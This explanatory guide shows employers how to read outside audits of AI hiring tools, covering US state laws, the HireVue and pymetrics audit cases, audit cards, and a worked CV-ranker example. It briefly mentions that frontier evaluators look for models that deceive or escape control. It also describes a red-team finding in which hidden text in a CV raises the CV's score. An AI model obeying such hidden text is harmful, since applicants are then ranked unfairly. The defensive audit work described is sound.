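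Illinois has the firmest requirement. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, an employer cannot expect a report under the law on the model it uses.

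California is building the auditing profession first. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which GovBuddy's copy of the bill defines as AI auditors designated by the state for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters, the state's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to identify standards. An earlier version would have made a new state commission responsible for standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts testified for the California measures, lists SB 813 among the laws that states enacted in 2026 but gives no signing date, so anyone relying on the law should confirm its status and final text with the state.

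The Coalition lists a companion measure, AB 1405, that matters more directly to employers. It creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. An employer in California should ask a candidate firm whether the measure applies to the planned work and whether the firm will register. Virginia's legislature has so far only asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

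Two federal proposals would also build up outside assessment, but neither is law. The IAPP reported in June 2026 that a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would greatly expand the audit requirement in the Illinois bill. In the Senate, a bill by John Hickenlooper would start with government guidelines. According to PolicyRisk, an advisory committee of up to 20 people would form within 90 days of the guidelines and spend up to a year recommending qualifications and accreditation rules for assessors. Even if Congress passed the bill now, accredited firms would be well over a year away.

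The Accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could mean a six-week pilot or a full audit. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of meeting the pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. An employer whose vendor uses a model from one of the six can conclude little from the deadline being met without knowing what the auditor examined.

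The EU code is also voluntary, but it addresses the evaluator's position more directly than the Accord does. The European think tank interface argued that the code could allow thorough outside evaluation while protecting commercially sensitive details.

### Three ways the rules could fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. The rules guard against some of these failures better than others.

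They do best on the first. Illinois's statute covers a developer's governance and security, which tests of a finished model cannot assess, and the embedded pilots examine training. The Accord is weaker because a company can give its auditor a narrow question. SB 813 audits could also be too narrow, because the bill defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Risks that state law does not mention may therefore fall outside the audit.

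The rules offer little to a job applicant. Illinois's law is about catastrophic risk, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly looking for models that deceive or escape control. An applicant is far more likely to lose an interview because of a badly designed system for ranking candidates, though the other dangers are serious and some people would reasonably put them first. Extending audits to everyday harms does not guarantee that they will help, since the Center itself says New York City's hiring law appears too narrow to have changed what employers do.

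The third failure is the hardest to rule out. In Illinois, under the EU code and under the Accord, the developer picks its own assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a vendor pays for its own audit. State designation in California could at least exclude unqualified firms. Publication matters as much as selection, because a developer that tells customers "independent experts have examined our model" while keeping the experts' evidence redacted gets most of the commercial benefit of an audit and little of the scrutiny. A vendor can then repeat that claim in its brochure for a CV ranker that the experts never saw.

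## Reading the report and acting on it

The employer should find out what the assessor did before turning to the headline finding. "No evidence of bias" means much more if the assessor analysed 20,000 real applicants than if it only read the vendor's policies.

| Question | Reason for caution, using the CV ranker |
|---|---|
| Who commissioned the report? | The vendor chose and paid the assessor |
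| Which product and version did the assessor test? | The vendor has since changed the language model |
| What was the assessor trying to find out? | It compared men with women, but ignored career breaks |
| What access did it get, and what did the vendor refuse? | The report mentions "full cooperation" and gives no list |
| What data did it use? | The CVs came from engineers, or the assessor invented them |
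| How uncertain are the figures? | The report gives a ratio without the number of applicants |
| Who could edit the text? | The vendor approved the final version |
| What has changed since? | The employer has a new cut-off or is hiring for other jobs |

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit come with a standard set of background facts, either as a separate card or within the report. The card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the client chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For the CV ranker, one assumption might be that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. The auditors should also list "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would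 make the findings out of date.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems on how much of this the auditors disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) under each heading. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None of the reports gave criteria for when the audit would become obsolete. Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they examined called for reports to disclose the auditors' access.

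These scores measure how much a report discloses, so a completed card helps an employer judge an audit but doesn't show that the audit was good. For example, assessors who disclose that nobody reviewed their report, and explain why, get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be unable to verify what a card contains, and that filling one in is a burden for small firms. An employer commissioning its own assessment can write the six headings into the contract, so the assessor keeps the necessary records from the start.

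*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends similar disclosures and gives more detail on uncertainty and secrecy. In its example, a system answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent for its accuracy on similar questions. For a rival that gets 87, the interval is about 79 to 92 per cent, so a buyer should not choose between them on those four points alone.

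ISED also advises evaluators to decide what to withhold from each audience. If a red team finds that hidden text raises a CV's score, the vendor needs the exact wording to fix the fault. Evaluators might give the wording to a regulator under controls, but they should tell the public only that such an attack worked and how often.

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells video interviews and tests for screening applicants. In spring 2020 it had ORCAA, the algorithm-audit firm, examine its ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career candidates. The assessments used recorded answers and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability. In the case ORCAA considered, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

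ORCAA read HireVue's documents, asked its staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail, and then agreed with HireVue on a list of repairs. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that this was not a comprehensive audit, that it had not covered assessments built for particular customers, and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which repairs the company had made.

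In its January press release, HireVue (2021) announced that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" and called the case "representative". ORCAA's sentence began with "The assessments", meaning the ones it had examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, which made the finding sound as if it covered everything the company sold.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports the criticism that followed and HireVue's reply. The company pointed out that it had made the report available and that the press release named the specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. ORCAA did not write this, though it may be true. Readers also had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat, and this made checking harder than it should have been.

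ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access, so the audit may have been narrow because of ORCAA's method rather than a refusal. A reader can tell which of these explains the scope only if the report records what the assessor requested.

A customer using the ready-made graduate assessments could conclude that HireVue had a documented procedure for finding and reducing group differences, and that an outside reviewer had found it acceptable. The customer could not conclude that different groups of its own applicants would pass at similar rates, or that high scorers would be good at the job. ORCAA considered whether the scores matched those from trained reviewers and psychometric tests, but not whether they predicted later job performance.

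### pymetrics and Northeastern University

The hiring-software company pymetrics (later acquired by Harver) gave its auditors much more access. Applicants played twelve games, and a model compared their play with that of the client's best employees. The company claimed that every model passed the four-fifths rule before release, and agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 to check this claim.

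*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) calls this a "cooperative audit". The company, pymetrics, paid through a grant to the university, and the auditors say all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, and the auditors kept the final say over the text. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but the academics say the company did not alter the methods or results. The auditors also published the contract and budget on their *Algorithm Audits* page.

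They examined the source code and records from seven completed customer projects, one of which came with its full data. All of this stayed on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided. They asked five questions:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use applicants' sex or race as inputs? | No |
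| Could a client get a biased model past the tests by manipulating its data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely |
| Does the method of filling in missing data distort the bias test? | It affects groups differently, but not enough to matter for the four-fifths rule |

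The auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, wrote that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to a long list of limits. By agreement, they did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also left out customised models, the company's checks on models already in use, and whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. At the company's request, they removed a section on model training from their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They told readers why and directed them to a version without the trade secrets.

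A buyer could conclude from the audit that in summer 2020 the company's standard process tested models for bias as the company claimed, but not that a particular model would treat a particular employer's applicants equally. The bias test used data from earlier players who had volunteered their sex and race, and the auditors could not confirm that these people resembled future applicants.

Later evidence shows why that limit mattered. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. Seven months later, Fortune (2026) reported on a study of more than 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics. More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the algorithm's results would trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. One of the researchers told Marketplace that the algorithm was racially biased even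 though the company works to prevent that bias.

The study does not prove the audit wrong, because the auditors checked a procedure that pymetrics applied before release, while the study examined what happened to real applicants. An employer would have been misled if it took "passed" as a forecast, but it could have learned from the audit's stated limits that it needed to check its own selection rates.

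### Narrow audits and broad claims

Vendors still stretch favourable findings. A covering summary to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on the successor to the pymetrics product, tells customers that compliance with the audit rules ensures the tools are "fair and unbiased". The audit was for New York City's Local Law 144, which has no pass mark, so complying with it cannot ensure that a tool is fair. An employer should find the quoted sentence in the full report and read the paragraphs around it, and should treat the quotation as advertising if the vendor won't supply the report.

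A claim that a tool is fair can be accurate and still mislead if the tool judges everyone poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality".

Some critics say the early reports were not audits. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew (2022) that the HireVue and pymetrics reports did not qualify as audits because the field had no standards. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* rates the pymetrics audit much more highly and suggests that the HireVue one might count only as a case study or review.

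But even a limited audit can lead to improvements. HireVue set aside about 5 per cent of video answers for a person to score because they had too little content. Analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that the share set aside differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. That doesn't mean the algorithm scored them fairly, but without the audit HireVue might not have noticed the gap.

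ORCAA listed each repair as done before the audit, done since, in progress or planned, so a later assessor would know what to check. The list also keeps readers from giving the audit too much credit, since HireVue had begun removing facial analysis before the audit.

Brookings contrasts this with Amazon, which found that its CV-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. A Reuters reporter revealed it a few years later. Companies already have reasons to avoid audits. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared finding a problem their client couldn't fix. If critics attack every narrow audit, more companies may decide against having one, so it makes more sense to criticise the exaggerated press release.

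### Five possible decisions

Diakopoulos points out that audits do not guarantee accountability, because somebody still has to act on the information. After reading a report, an employer can choose between five responses:

| Decision | When it makes sense for the CV ranker |
|---|---|
| Accept | The report covers the current version and similar jobs, and the employer can tolerate the remaining doubts |
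| Accept with conditions | The results are good, but the vendor must supply something by a fixed date, such as a change log |
| Restrict the use | The evidence is too weak to justify automatic rejection, but recruiters can still use the product to summarise CVs |
| Demand a fix and retest | The assessor found a specific fault that the vendor can probably repair |
| Refuse | The fault is serious and the vendor can't or won't repair it, or nobody can test the main risk |

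A buyer can use HireVue's rule, as ORCAA describes it, to choose between restricting a product's use and refusing the product. If a group difference was both large and statistically significant, HireVue would not release the assessment. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it would advise customers not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone. An employer could apply the same rule to a ranker with an impact ratio of 0.76 based on only 45 women. That result is too uncertain to justify refusing the ranker but worrying enough to rule out using it to reject candidates automatically.

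Someone has to enforce conditions and restrictions. If nobody checks whether the change log arrived, the employer has in effect accepted the product unconditionally. A restriction achieves little if recruiters keep sorting CVs by score.

### When to assess again

The employer should decide in advance which events will reopen the question. For the CV ranker, they might include:

- The vendor changes the underlying model, the scoring instructions or the software that extracts text from CVs.
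- The employer changes the cut-off, hires for a different kind of job or recruits from a different group of people.
- The product gains a new power, such as emailing applicants.
- The women's impact ratio falls by more than 0.05 over several hundred applicants.
- Someone reports a serious fault in this product or a similar one.
- Twelve months pass without any of these events.

A change by the vendor can affect many employers at once, so one retest of the change could serve all of them. Frida Polli, then Harver's chief data scientist, told Bloomberg Government (*Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*) that changing her algorithm would "impact all my clients".

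Not every event requires a full assessment. If the employer has kept the CVs from the last test, it can run them again after an update. If the scores have hardly changed, it can reasonably keep relying on the old findings about scoring. If the product gained the ability to send email, it would need a security test instead.

### A finding on the CV ranker

Suppose the employer has not yet signed the contract, and its assessor has tested whether career breaks explain why women score lower. The central finding might read:

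> The employer commissioned and paid for this test of version 4.2 of the ranker. The assessor used a test account with the employer's settings and a cut-off of 60. It took 500 CVs from last year's applicants for customer-service jobs and added a one-year career break to a copy of each, moving earlier jobs back a year so that total experience stayed the same. The copies scored 6.0 points lower on average (95 per cent confidence interval: 5.3 to 6.7). The ranker passed 285 originals and 225 copies. The vendor supplied raw scores but refused to show the scoring instructions, and the assessor had no access to the language model's internals. The assessor therefore cannot say whether the instructions or the model causes the penalty, or how much of the gap between men and women the penalty explains. The vendor could correct factual errors in this text but could not change the conclusions. The finding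 lapses if the vendor changes the model or the instructions, or if the employer uses the ranker for other jobs.

The employer can use this finding to demand a fix and a retest. It can see that the ranker penalises career breaks without knowing why, and the vendor can look for the cause in its own instructions. The employer gives the vendor 30 days to fix the problem. The assessor then runs a new set of 500 CVs, with breaks of different lengths and descriptions.

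The employer will sign if the upper end of the new confidence interval is below 1 point and the women's impact ratio in a repeat of its own trial is at least 0.80. Otherwise it will refuse. If the ranker passes, the vendor can truthfully advertise that an outside assessor found little or no penalty for career breaks in one version, for one kind of job, but not that the assessor found the ranker free of bias.
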